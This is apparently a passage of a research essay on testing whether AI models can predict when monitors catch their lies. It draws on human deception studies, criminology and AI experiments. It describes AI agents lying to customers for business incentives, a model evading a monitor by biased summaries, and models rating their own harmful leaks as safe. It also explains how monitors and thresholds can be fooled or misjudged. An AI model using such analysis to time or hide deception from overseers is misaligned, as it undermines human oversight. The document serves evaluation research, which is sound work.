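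A wrong belief about the monitor can distort the estimate just as much. Suppose the monitor catches 60 percent of lies ($d = 0.6$) and half of its detections are visible ($v = 0.5$). After silence, the correct estimate of the probability that the lie was detected is 0.43. A deceiver who thinks the monitor catches only 20 percent of lies will say 0.11. One who is right about the detection rate but thinks that 90 percent of detections are visible will say 0.13. Because different mistakes can produce nearly the same answer, a tester who wants to identify the mistake has to ask about $d$ and $v$ separately.

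Experience doesn't necessarily correct these beliefs. A deceiver who sees only reactions can learn how often they occur, which is $d$ times $v$, but not $d$ or $v$ separately. A monitor that catches 90 percent of lies and shows 10 percent of its detections produces a reaction to 9 lies in 100, as does one that catches 10 percent and shows 90 percent of its detections. After silence, the chance that the lie was caught is 89 percent with the first monitor and 1 percent with the second, and the deceiver couldn't learn which monitor it faced by telling more lies.

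Silence can also reverse which of two lies is more likely to have been caught. Suppose a monitor catches a crude lie 80 percent of the time, and 90 percent of those detections are visible to the deceiver. It catches a subtler lie 50 percent of the time, but only 20 percent of those detections are visible. If both lies meet with silence, the chance that the monitor caught the crude lie is 29 percent, compared with 44 percent for the subtle one.

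Reactions are ambiguous too. Users ask pointed questions about true statements, and software fails for dull reasons. Let $f$ be the chance that something resembling a reaction follows a missed lie. Then

$$P(\text{caught} \mid \text{reaction}) = \frac{dv}{dv + (1-d)f}$$

With $d = 0.6$, $v = 0.5$ and $f = 0.1$, a reaction raises the chance that the lie was caught from 0.60 to 0.88, rather than to 1. If $f$ is also 0.5, reactions are as common after missed lies as after caught ones, so the right estimate is 0.60 whether or not the deceiver sees a reaction.

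The same arithmetic shows how much reliable reactions can inflate a test score. The monitor in the earlier example catches 60 lies in 100 and visibly reacts to half of those it catches, with no false reactions. A model that can't distinguish risky lies from safe ones can still assign a detection probability of 1 to the 30 lies that drew a reaction and 0.43 to the other 70. Its AUROC is 0.75, higher than the 0.71 of Model B, which could partly distinguish risky lies from safe ones. Among the 70 lies that drew no reaction, its AUROC is 0.5. A test of whether a model can detect its own success without relying on reactions has to score it on those 70 lies.

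A deceiver must also recognise when something is a reaction to its behaviour. *Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha, 2026) tested models in simulated tasks where the environment reacted to suspicious actions. Most models rarely concluded that their reasoning was being read, though one did so in up to a quarter of episodes.

### Reading a doubtful listener

There is much more evidence about people. Interpersonal deception theory, developed by the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon, treats a lie as part of a conversation in which each side responds to the other. According to the summary in McGraw Hill's *Theory Abstracts*, the strain of lying shows in how liars communicate, but listeners usually miss the signs because they tend to assume people are truthful. When a listener does look doubtful, the liar can adjust to calm the suspicion, but only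 if the liar notices the doubt.

In *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues studied pairs of people, half of them friends and half strangers. One person in each pair interviewed the other, who either lied or told the truth. The experimenters made some interviewers moderately suspicious and others highly suspicious, and left the rest unsuspicious. The interviewees noticed when their interviewers were suspicious.

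This is evidence that people can read a listener's attitude, but the suspicion came from the experimenters, not from anything the interviewee said. An interviewee who noticed it learned something about $d$, because she now knew that this listener was more likely than most to doubt a lie. She didn't learn that the listener had seen through a particular answer, since an honest interviewee could have met the same suspicion.

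In another test of the theory, Burgoon and Buller found that liars' relaxation and pleasantness changed over the conversation, which fits the idea that they were managing their image. But their manner may also have changed simply because they got used to the situation. The liars were vaguer, more uncertain and more reticent than truth-tellers, and they made a poorer impression overall despite any adjustments, though we don't know how much worse they would have looked without them.

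Critics, notably Timothy Levine and Steven McCornack, questioned how much liars adapt. Part of the argument was about the odd finding that listeners who ask probing questions tend to judge the speaker more honest. Supporters of the theory could say that liars notice the probing and improve their act. But the effect also appeared when people watched recordings in which the speaker behaved the same way with and without the probing questions, so it doesn't require the speaker to adapt.

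If liars do adapt, a listener may doubt a story after two minutes and believe it after ten. A liar who sensed the early doubt would be right about that moment but wrong about the final verdict. Testers therefore have to score a liar's estimate of whether they have been detected against the listener's verdict at the same point in the conversation.

### Guessing what the interviewer knows

A police suspect has to judge how much the interviewer knew before the conversation began. Pär Anders Granhag, Maria Hartwig and their co-workers have built an interviewing method around this judgement. In their account, a suspect estimates what evidence the interviewer has, then chooses a strategy for seeming innocent, which determines how much she reveals. *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions* sets out the premise that innocent suspects talk freely while guilty ones tend to withhold critical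 information.

A guilty suspect who thinks the interviewer already has the evidence gains little by withholding information and risks an obvious contradiction. Luke, Dawson and colleagues (2014), in *How Awareness of Possible Evidence Induces Forthcoming Counter-Interrogation Strategies*, found that awareness of possible evidence made suspects more forthcoming. Suspects may still be wrong about how much the interviewer knows, because interviewers have an interest in misleading them and can get them to overestimate it.

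*How do the questions asked affect suspects' perceptions of the interviewer's prior knowledge?* (Srivatsav, Luke and colleagues, 2020) examined what suspects infer from questions alone. In the study, 370 people imagined being a mechanic who smuggles gun parts. The story had three episodes: a shipment through an art museum, forged paperwork from a corrupt police officer, and a shipment through a dockyard. Participants read transcripts of a detective's questions about each episode in turn. After each transcript, they rated from 0 to 10 how much the detective already knew about all three episodes.

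Participants read general questions, questions containing correct details of the crime, or questions containing incorrect details. For half of the participants, the detective also stressed how important the details were. Only raising a topic had the predicted effect, and it was small (a standardised difference of 0.12). When the questions were general and the detective didn't stress the details, the average rating was 5.4 for an episode he hadn't asked about and 5.9 for one he had.

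It is more surprising that correct details had no effect. Naming the right dockyard is strong evidence that a detective knows something, while naming the wrong one suggests he is guessing. Yet without the added stress, participants rated the detective's knowledge of the episodes he had raised at 5.8 when his details were correct and 5.9 when they were wrong. They seem to have ignored the most informative clue they had. Srivatsav and colleagues warn that the differences between the questions may have been too slight, and people who only imagine being a suspect may pay less attention than a real one would. The study also couldn't measure participants' accuracy, because there was no true level of knowledge to compare their ratings with.

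### What offenders learn from arrest and escape

An arrest is a detection that nobody can overlook. Offenders therefore have an easier learning problem than someone facing a silent monitor, since they can simply compare their arrests with their crimes. Lochner (2003), in *Individual Perceptions of the Criminal Justice System*, worked out how a rational offender would do it. Let $E$ be the offender's current estimate of the chance of arrest and $V$ the variance of her belief, which is large when she is unsure. After one more crime the estimate becomes

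$$E + \frac{V}{E} \ \text{ if arrested}, \qquad E - \frac{V}{1-E} \ \text{ if not}$$

For example, suppose someone estimates her chance of arrest at 0.30, and holds that estimate as firmly as if she remembered ten crimes, three of which ended in arrest. An arrest for her next crime raises the estimate to 4/11, or 0.36, and an escape lowers it to 3/11, or 0.27. If she remembered a hundred crimes and thirty arrests, either outcome would change her estimate by less than one percentage point. Novices should therefore revise their estimates more than veterans after each crime.

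In Lochner's data on young American men, estimates of the chance of arrest changed in the direction this rule predicts. They fell among men who offended without being arrested and rose among those who were arrested. A sibling's crimes and arrests had similar effects, but the arrests of unrelated people did not.

The best-known measurement of the effect's size comes from *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011). It used data from the Pathways to Desistance study, which followed 1,354 young people from Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years after a court had found them responsible for a serious offence (*Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015). They were 16 on average at the start, and researchers interviewed them about their crimes and other topics every six months for three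 years, then once a year. Anwar and Loughran treated the number of arrests per self-reported crime as the signal the offenders learned from.

People who committed one crime and were arrested for it raised their estimate of the chance of being caught by 6.3 percent compared with those who weren't arrested. Because the signal is the ratio of arrests to crimes, one arrest among ten crimes would count for only about a tenth as much. Experienced offenders reacted less, as the theory predicts. An arrest for an aggressive crime also raised the perceived risk of being caught for crimes for money, though perhaps by slightly less.

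In the example with ten remembered crimes, the estimates after an arrest and after an escape differ by 1/11, or about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the 6.3 percent means points on the same scale, these offenders held their beliefs about as firmly as if they remembered fifteen crimes. That isn't unreasonable for teenagers with serious records, so a small reaction needn't mean that they ignored the evidence.

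Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga (2006), in *Deterring Delinquents*, found a similar pattern among high-risk youths in Denver. They asked the youths to estimate their chance of being picked up by the police for theft or violence, then compared the estimates of those with different records to the estimates of those who had neither offended nor been arrested.

| Record | Perceived risk for theft, compared with no record (points) | Perceived risk for violence, compared with no record (points) |
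|---|---|---|
| Arrested, at most 5 arrests per 100 crimes | −16 | −15 |
| Arrested, 6 to 25 per 100 | −8 | −12 |
| Arrested, more than 25 per 100 | −1 (not significant) | −4 (not significant) |
| Never arrested, 3 to 9 offences | −4 (not significant) | −8 |
| Never arrested, 10 or more offences | −10 | −11 |

Young people who had been arrested for a larger share of their crimes thought arrest more likely. This suggests that they learned from experience, but the finding, like the video experiment, compares different people. It doesn't show that any of them could tell which of their recent crimes the police would solve.

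Other results fit less well. In the National Youth Survey, Pogarsky and colleagues found that arrests had little effect on how certain people thought punishment was, while offending made it seem less certain. Long experience of crime also didn't weaken the effect of recent offending, which is hard to reconcile with experienced offenders already having settled views of the risk.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) reanalysed the Pathways data together with a Denver survey and found that people arrested shortly before an interview had raised their risk estimates by a relatively large amount. Among those arrested earlier in the period the interview covered, the effect was small and not statistically significant. A study that averages both groups will find a weak effect or none. A rational learner wouldn't lower an estimate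 just because time had passed. However, some of these young people may have committed more crimes since their arrest and got away with them, which would be a good reason to lower it.

Punishment makes some people think they are less likely to be punished again. *Can punishment encourage offending* (Pogarsky and Piquero, 2003) considers two possible explanations for reports that punished people thought punishment less certain than unpunished people did. One is selection, since the most committed offenders may be punished more often and worry less about punishment, both before and after it. The other is what they call resetting, which is the gambler's fallacy, the same mistake as expecting heads after a run of tails. A driver whom the police have just caught drunk may feel that she would have to be extremely unlucky to be caught again.

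Resetting seems to occur in some people. Pogarsky, Roche and Pickett (2017), in *Offender Decision-Making in Criminology*, report that the 2003 study found it particularly among people with little experience of offending. Yet novices are the people who should raise their estimate of the likelihood of detection most after an arrest. Piquero and Piquero (2012) also found that people tended to lower their estimate after being punished, even though they generally overestimated the likelihood. Matsueda and colleagues, however, looked for the gambler's fallacy in Denver and didn't find it.

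Even the starting estimate can be rather arbitrary. Pogarsky and colleagues describe an experiment in which people put the chance of arrest for stealing a purse from a parked car at 21 percent. Others, told to assume that the police had tracked a phone in the purse, put it at 42 percent. The experimenters meant to test whether people would make the logical error of rating a specific story as more likely than the general one that includes it. But people may well have thought they were being asked how likely arrest is if the police are tracking the phone, and a higher answer to that question is sensible.

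Their review also includes a more convincing set of experiments on anchoring. Showing people a number, even an uninformative one, before they estimated the risk of arrest shifted their estimates, but they still ranked different crimes in a consistent order. As with Model B, the ranking could be informative even where the estimates themselves were wrong.

### The deceivers who carry on

Learning from experience can leave active deceivers with worse estimates than people in general, even if everybody learns rationally. Lochner's explanation is that those who continue are disproportionately the ones who have been lucky. If the true chance of arrest is 0.30, imagine that a hundred people start with that estimate and hold it as firmly as if it were based on ten past crimes. Each will commit a crime as long as they put the risk below one third. After one crime, the 30 who were arrested raise their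 estimate to 0.36 and stop, while the 70 who escaped lower theirs to 0.27 and continue. The average estimate across all hundred is still 0.30, but every active offender now underestimates the risk.

Silent detection makes this much worse. A deceiver who counts every silence as an escape will, after enough lies, come to believe the detection rate is $dv$. If a monitor catches 60 percent of lies and visibly reacts to one in ten of those it catches, she will estimate 6 percent. No visible reaction will contradict that estimate, so she will keep lying even though the monitor catches most of her lies.

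## Choosing the lies and the verdicts to test against

Every case in a test of detection estimates needs two labels. The lie label records that the model knowingly deceived someone, and the verdict label records whether the monitor flagged that act. Testers usually have to infer the lie label, since nobody can look up what a model believes. They can also get the verdict label wrong, for example by counting a flag that was about something else in the transcript.

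Labeling honest mistakes as lies can make a model look much better at predicting detection than it is. Suppose a tester labels 100 false statements as lies, but 40 of them are honest mistakes. The monitor flags a random 30 of the 60 real lies and none of the mistakes. The model estimates the chance of a flag at 0.5 for every lie and 0.05 for every mistake, since it treats its mistakes as true. Its AUROC is 0.79 over all 100 statements but 0.5 over the 60 lies. The higher score comes from separating lies from honest mistakes, which is a different skill from predicting which lies will be flagged. If the monitor also flagged half of the mistakes, the signed error (the average estimate minus the actual flag rate) would be −0.18 over all 100 statements. The model would then seem overconfident about escaping detection, even though its average estimate for the lies was exactly right.

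Wrongly recorded verdicts tend to make a model look worse at telling which of its lies were caught. If a monitor flags 40 of 100 lies, a model that identifies exactly which ones has an AUROC of 1. If the tester records one verdict in ten wrongly, at random, the same model scores 0.89.

### What counts as a knowing falsehood

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) needed labels for 163,016 transcripts to train lie detectors, and their paper, *Telling FIBS*, gives the most careful recent definition. A reply contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts something the model believes to be false, regardless of intent. *Did you lie?* also bases its definition on the model's belief.

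They accept any of three kinds of evidence about what a model believes. The first is contextual evidence, as when a tool's output shows that a test failed but the agent tells the user it passed. The second is neutral elicitation, which means removing the pressure to lie and finding that the model then gives the opposite answer with high probability. In one experiment, they asked each multiple-choice question ten times, kept the questions where all ten answers agreed, and then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer. The third is belief instilled by training, which includes both well-known facts and beliefs that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

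The verdict also depends on where the evidence against the lie is. A monitor can catch a lie by reading carefully if the conversation contradicts it, but may be unable to if the evidence is elsewhere. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor reading only the text could not tell the lie from the honest denial. Lies that the conversation contradicts are therefore better for testing, as long as the tester controls how much of the contradicting evidence the monitor sees, because a monitor that sees all of it may catch every lie.

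The dataset is less useful here than the definition. Testing whether a model knows when its own lies have worked requires lies that the model told, but other models or scripts wrote nearly all of the lies in the dataset. Also, the estimated labelling error of 0.74 percent comes from checking the labels against the judgements of another model, Claude Fable 5, so it would miss any mistake that the original labelling shared with that model.

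### What can pass for lying

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate a detector of strategic deception, defined as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Several of the paper's reasons also apply to knowing falsehoods.

Some deception is a reflex. An opossum plays dead without any view about what predators believe, while a poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will conclude. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing applicants from other countries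 more critically. It may have planned this, but Smith and colleagues think a learned habit is more likely. A model with such a habit could evade the monitor every time without estimating its chances of being caught.

Role-play causes a different problem. In one scenario from MASK, a test of model honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has been hiding a security breach and must now answer the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, and also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. An author whose character lies isn't lying to the reader. It would also be unclear whose detection the model was estimating, since the President might be unlikely to find out, while someone reading the whole script would almost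 certainly notice the lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, take the opposite view of role-play. They define lying relative to what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a model told to be a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. Their reason is that users see the same falsehood whatever caused it. That is sensible for protecting users, but it is too broad for this question, because a model that is openly following its instructions may not be trying to hide anything. Their check on belief is worth copying, though. They sampled five answers to each question under a plain assistant prompt and discarded the question if the answers didn't agree with the facts.

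A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the MASK characters and identify itself correctly, but they found it very difficult to stop it from claiming to be Qwen. If Gemini sincerely believed the prompt, its claim was an error rather than a lie. This possibility is a weakness of neutral elicitation, which assumes that a model's beliefs stay the same from one context to another. The multiple-choice experiment has the same weakness because its hint referred to an answer key, which might reasonably change a model's mind.

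Even deliberate falsehoods aren't always attempts to deceive. When a user who claimed to be building a biological weapon asked Gemma 3 27B a question about viruses, it often gave a wrong answer followed by a statement that the error was deliberate. Any monitor would catch that, and the model would predict as much, so a few such cases could raise the AUROC without providing evidence about concealed lies. The test set should also exclude ordinary confusion. Asad and colleagues exclude miscalculations, misread options, typing errors and open disagreement, and don't treat a contradiction alone as sufficient evidence of deception.

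Training a model to lie doesn't remove the difficulty. *Did you lie?* surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. Its own trained models had to pass a stricter check. For example, a model that believed the user was a woman but denied knowing this would still use feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French.

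Verifying a lie is always partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it said is itself a form of lie detection. The verified lies therefore include only those that somebody has a way to detect. *Did you lie?* verified its trained models' beliefs mainly from their written reasoning. A judge that read the reasoning then identified lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while the other detectors each had a median between 0.50 and 0.65. The judge's advantage came partly from selecting lies that were visible in the reasoning. In a test of detection estimates, a monitor that reads the same evidence the tester used to verify the lies will have an inflated catch rate for the same reason.

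### Checking knowledge before counting a lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives the best example of labeling lies by first checking what the model knows. Eighteen models played customer-service agents in 112 cases about refunds, deposits, insurance claims and similar matters. In 64 cases, a written policy entitled the customer to what they wanted, and in the other 48 the agent was right to refuse.

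Before each conversation, the model that would act as the agent read the policy and the customer's record and stated what the customer was entitled to, with no customer present and nothing at stake. Only cases it got right counted towards the lying rate. In the three versions of the conversation, the agent had either a private business reason to avoid paying, explicit instructions to deny the entitlement, or instructions to resolve the request accurately. Under the accurate instructions, none of the models with reported results made false claims in more than 2.1 percent of cases, so confusion can explain few of the lies in the other two versions.

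The check covers only the entitlement, so it doesn't test other false statements, such as a fee invented by an agent that admits a refund is available. About a third of the lies told under the business incentive came from conversations where the agent disclosed the entitlement at some point. Leaving out those lies lowers the lying rate from 21.9 to 14.7 percent.

The study also varied how much the customer, played by GPT-4o-mini, trusted the agent at the start. Trusting customers tended to accept explanations, while distrustful ones tended to look up the policy. The figures below cover the eleven models that, under the incentive, lied often enough to compare.

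| Version | Customer's initial trust | Cases with a lie | Lies the customer detected | Lies that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business incentive | Low | about 38% | 72% | 18% |
| Business incentive | High | about 38% | 32% | 58% |
| Told to deceive | Low | about 91% | 95% | 5% |
| Told to deceive | High | about 91% | 57% | 43% |

The agents lied to distrustful customers as often as to trusting ones, although a distrustful customer was more than twice as likely to catch a lie told under the incentive. Adaptive evasion should produce fewer lies to distrustful customers, so this result shows no sign of it. But the agents had to infer the customer's attitude from her messages, and many may have committed to a story before she showed any doubt. Nobody asked the agents how likely they thought they were to be caught.

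Trust, which runs from 0 to 1, also changed during the test. One detected lie lowers a customer's trust from a starting value of 0.85 to about 0.37, a level at which she is already sceptical, so the table probably understates how much trust matters. Trust also complicates a test of detection estimates, because it makes the verdict depend heavily on the customer. A model could do well by recognising suspicious customers without knowing which of its lies were weak, so a tester should also score the estimates separately at each level of trust.

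The detection rates count a lie as detected only if the customer's messages show that she caught it. A customer who privately disbelieves the agent but takes the store credit anyway counts as fooled. The study therefore measures the product $dv$, the chance of a visible detection, rather than $d$. A tester could easily fix this by looking for silent detections in the brief private thought that the simulated customer writes before each action.

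### Choosing the monitor

A human reader is the natural choice if the question is whether a model can fool people, but people are slow and expensive, and one person's verdict partly reflects quirks that no model could predict. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, two people labelled just 60 conversations to check GPT-5.1, which graded the rest. GPT-5.1 agreed with their consensus 93 percent of the time, although they rejected about one in eleven of its lie labels.

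Model readers can give thousands of verdicts, and each model's verdicts are fairly consistent when it grades the same conversations again. Over three rounds of grading, GPT-5.1's verdict changed on only one of the 60 conversations. Different models agree much less. When the researchers regraded stored conversations, GPT-5.4-mini's detection rates differed from GPT-5.1's by 27 percentage points on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's differed by about 8. A model can therefore sensibly estimate its chance of being caught only if the question specifies the monitor.

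Hollinsworth and colleagues expect monitors developed in China to miss false answers to politically sensitive questions, because those monitors would give similar answers themselves. Providers of several commercial models also blocked many of the researchers' monitoring requests. Recording a blocked request as a missed lie, rather than a missing verdict, makes the monitor look worse than it is.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity instead of its text can respond to things that usually accompany truth rather than to truth itself. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight of them on datasets that separated the two, including sums where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Every detector failed at least one test. If such a detector is the monitor, a model trying to predict its verdicts would have to guess what the detector actually responds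 to.

Any monitor's verdict has to be about the particular lie. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia, a party game in which a secret minority tries to avoid exposure, and name the two mafia members. In games between AI players, it named at least one of them correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for random guesses. But the verdict is about a player, so it can't show which statement gave the player away. Kao and colleagues also count everything a mafia member says as a lie, because the role is deceptive. That suits their aim of comparing how well humans and models hide, but in a test of detection estimates it would count many truthful remarks as lies.

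A panel of readers averages out individual quirks and gives a graded result, such as five flags out of seven. The tester then needs a rule for turning the votes into a verdict. Suppose seven readers each independently have a 60 percent chance of flagging a lie. The panel catches 99.8 percent of lies if one flag is enough, 71 percent if a majority is required, and 3 percent if the vote must be unanimous.

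### The threshold sets the base rate

A single monitor also needs a rule for deciding which steps to flag. Hollinsworth and colleagues used monitors that give each step of an agent's work a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and they set the threshold so that only 1 percent of innocent steps exceed it. Changing this limit on false alarms would change the share of deceptive steps that the monitor catches, and therefore the base rate against which a tester scores the model's estimates.

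Small technical choices in a detector can greatly change how many lies it catches. *Did you lie?* re-examined a detector that had reportedly caught 96 percent of lies in a role-playing test at a 1 percent false alarm rate. The released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual words and word fragments, when it should have used the average score of each whole response. With the threshold corrected, the same detector caught 73.2 percent. If a model had estimated its chance of being caught at 85 percent, that estimate would have been 11 points too low for the first version and about 12 points too high for the second.

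This makes signed error hard to interpret unless the model knows how strict the monitor is. AUROC is less sensitive to the threshold, but it can still change because moving the threshold changes which lies count as caught. A tester can reduce both problems by using a separate set of lies to choose a threshold at which the monitor catches a moderate share, fixing that threshold before collecting any estimates, and keeping the raw scores so that others can try different thresholds.

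False alarms add up over a long task. If errors are independent, a monitor with a 1 percent false-alarm rate per step has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one of 100 innocent steps. If the agent also lied during that task, a careless tester would count that false alarm as catching the lie. For each lie label, the customer-service study requires its judge to quote the false claim, and a program checks that the quotation matches something the agent said. The same safeguard would work for verdicts.

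### A worked case: Werewolf

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) collected almost everything a test needs. They had AI players play 100 games of Werewolf, which is much like Mafia. Each game had two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer who could learn one player's role each night, and a Doctor who could protect one player from being killed. After every public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether the statement was deceptive, and the other players privately rated how suspicious they found it.

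| Role | Statements | Speaker called it deceptive | Average suspicion | Average share of listeners who flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 47.9% | 49.8% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 53.3% | 60.1% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 55.1% | 61.8% |
| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 60.8% | 60.5% |

The Werewolves drew somewhat more suspicion than the Villagers, but the Seer and the Doctor, who are on the Villagers' side, drew even more. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the Seer's and Doctor's habit of withholding information. When listeners flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker agreed about 72 percent of the time, but speakers called 69.4 percent of all statements deceptive, so random flags would have done nearly as well. The suspicion ratings had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.58.

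The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The abstract reports 7,320 statements, while the results section reports 324 and an average of 32.4 per game, which would make 3,240 over 100 games. A breakdown by type of deception covers 710 statements, but speakers called only 40 percent of them deceptive. The abstract says Werewolves deceived in 31 percent of turns, but the counts by role show deception in 76 percent of their statements. The study is therefore more useful for its design than for its exact rates.

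The speakers' own labels are too broad to identify lies. They include omission, which accounts for 129 of the 284 deceptive statements in the breakdown by type, and Villagers often admitted to hedging. Only 28 statements were fabrications, in which the speaker made up something entirely false. The assigned roles provide a better label, one that doesn't depend on self-report. Each player's instructions state its role, so a Werewolf that claims to be a Villager contradicts its own context, which meets the strictest of Hollinsworth and colleagues' criteria.

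The panel of listeners judging a Werewolf's statements shouldn't include the other Werewolf, who already knows the truth. Agarwal and colleagues also keep a running suspicion score, made up of 70 percent of the newest rating and 30 percent of the previous score. If a listener's running score for a player is 0.8 and the listener rates the next statement at 0.2, the new score is 0.38, so some of the old distrust carries over to a statement that raised little suspicion. The separate ratings are therefore a better verdict than the running score. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a single statement, using 1,224 accusations and expressions of suspicion from 200 Werewolf games. Models playing the listeners reported what they believed about the accuser and the accused before each message, and then how far the message had shifted each belief.

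In WOLF, speakers recorded whether they had been deceptive, how confident they were in that label, what kind of deception it was and why they had used it, but Agarwal and colleagues never asked them whether they expected the others to believe them. Adding another private question after each statement, about how many of the remaining players would flag it, would turn the game into a test of detection estimates, since the verdicts arrive straight afterwards. The test would need many more games, though, if outright fabrications are as rare as the breakdown suggests.

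## Getting the model's own estimate

The Werewolf games did not include this private question. If a tester added it, the model's answer might depend on where she put the question, how she worded it and what the model stood to gain from answering truthfully.

Suppose a coding agent tells its user that all the tests passed when one failed. A tester wants to know how likely the agent thinks it is that a monitor will flag this message. She could have the agent add a probability to the message, or ask for one in a later turn. She could paste the message into a fresh conversation and ask the same model there. Or, instead of asking for a probability, she could offer the agent a choice that benefits it only if the monitor missed the lie.

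### Where to put the question

If the agent gives its estimate in the same turn as the lie, it still has access to everything it used to produce the lie. But it has to know about the question in advance, and an agent that expects to estimate its chance of being flagged may write a different message, or an honest one. The monitor could also read the estimate, and "70 percent likely to be flagged" under a claim about tests would be nearly enough evidence on its own to flag the claim. Asad and colleagues had models rate their answers in the same response, then removed the ratings before the monitor read it. A test of detection estimates would have to remove the estimates in the same way.

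Asking the model for its estimate after it has lied avoids influencing the lie, but the question can still change the estimate, because a user who suddenly brings up monitoring seems to suspect something. Asking the same question after honest statements would show how much the question itself affects the estimate.

It is also unclear whether questioning a model afterwards recovers an estimate it made while deceiving or prompts it to make a new one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) investigates whether a model works out its confidence while answering or only on request, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that it does so while answering and retrieves the result when asked. That research is about a model's confidence that its answer is right. An agent that never considered the monitor while lying would have no detection estimate to retrieve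 and would have to produce one when asked.

In a fresh conversation, the model gets the message without the history behind it. The message may not show that a test failed, or which part of the story the agent invented. The model therefore has much the same information as a monitor that reads only the conversation, which could make it better at predicting that monitor's verdict. But its prediction is weak evidence of what the agent believed when it lied, and a different model could have made the same prediction.

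### Going easy on one's own work

The best evidence that placement matters comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions for correctness or risk, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. In one format, the model produced an action and rated it in the same response. In another, the action appeared as the model's own earlier turn before the user asked for a rating. In the baseline, a user presented the action in a new conversation without implying that the model had produced it. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own, a tendency the researchers call self-attribution bias.

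They could measure the damage most precisely with code. The models wrote patches for real software problems, and each project's own tests showed which patches worked. GPT-5's ratings of its patches separated working ones from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline format, 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn and 0.92 in a later turn. This means that, given a random working patch and a random failing one, GPT-5 ranked them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in the baseline format, 11% in the same turn and 8% in a later turn.

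The ordering got worse because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of working ones. Subtracting a constant was enough to fix Model B's estimates, but it wouldn't fix these. The baseline figure of 0.99 is remarkably high for a judge that only reads code. Perhaps most of the failing patches were plainly wrong, in which case the bias could have a larger or smaller effect where the mistakes are subtler.

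Self-attribution could have a large effect on judgements of risk. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that urged unsafe practices, then kept the patches in which the model had followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the model's own. In a simulation where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline format but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Extreme changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

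Presenting an action as the model's own usually had much less effect if another model had produced it. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's. That comparison changes both the rater and the author, but Khullar and colleagues also had many pairs of models rate each other's work, and ratings were inflated mainly when a model rated its own. They infer that models recognise their own output in some way.

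Other tests with borrowed actions gave less consistent results. The bias appeared in computer-use scenarios that none of the models had produced. But with borrowed essays and similar texts, seven of the ten models judged the text more harmful, on average, when it appeared as their own, and Gemma 3 27B did so by 2.4 points. A tester who puts scripted lies into a model's earlier turns could therefore miss the bias or find the opposite one.

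Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating risky code had no consistent effect on the bias. Changing the stated author in the baseline format also made little difference. Average ratings of the same insecure patch typically stayed within half a point whether the prompt attributed it to the model, to another model, or to no one. Moving the action into a new conversation did reduce the bias, so that is the sensible choice for a developer who wants a reliable reviewer.

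An estimate from outside the agent's conversation may be the wrong one for a tester interested in adaptive evasion. An agent in the middle of a task would act on whatever estimate it has there, so if its position distorts that estimate, the distortion is part of what the tester wants to measure. She should therefore ask both inside and outside the agent's conversation, score the estimate from inside, and compare the two to see how much the agent's position matters.

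None of these ratings estimates the chance of detection. A model could rate a leak 0 out of 10 for risk because it judges the leak justified, and still assign a high probability to a monitor flagging it. It could also correctly label a statement a lie but give a low probability that anyone would notice. If leniency about risk carried over to forecasts of detection, models would underestimate their chance of being caught, the opposite of the illusion of transparency in people. This is only an inference, because Khullar and colleagues didn't ask their models what a monitor would do. A tester could check it by showing a model the same lie in all three formats, asking for both a risk rating and the probability of a flag, and comparing the probabilities with the monitor's verdicts.

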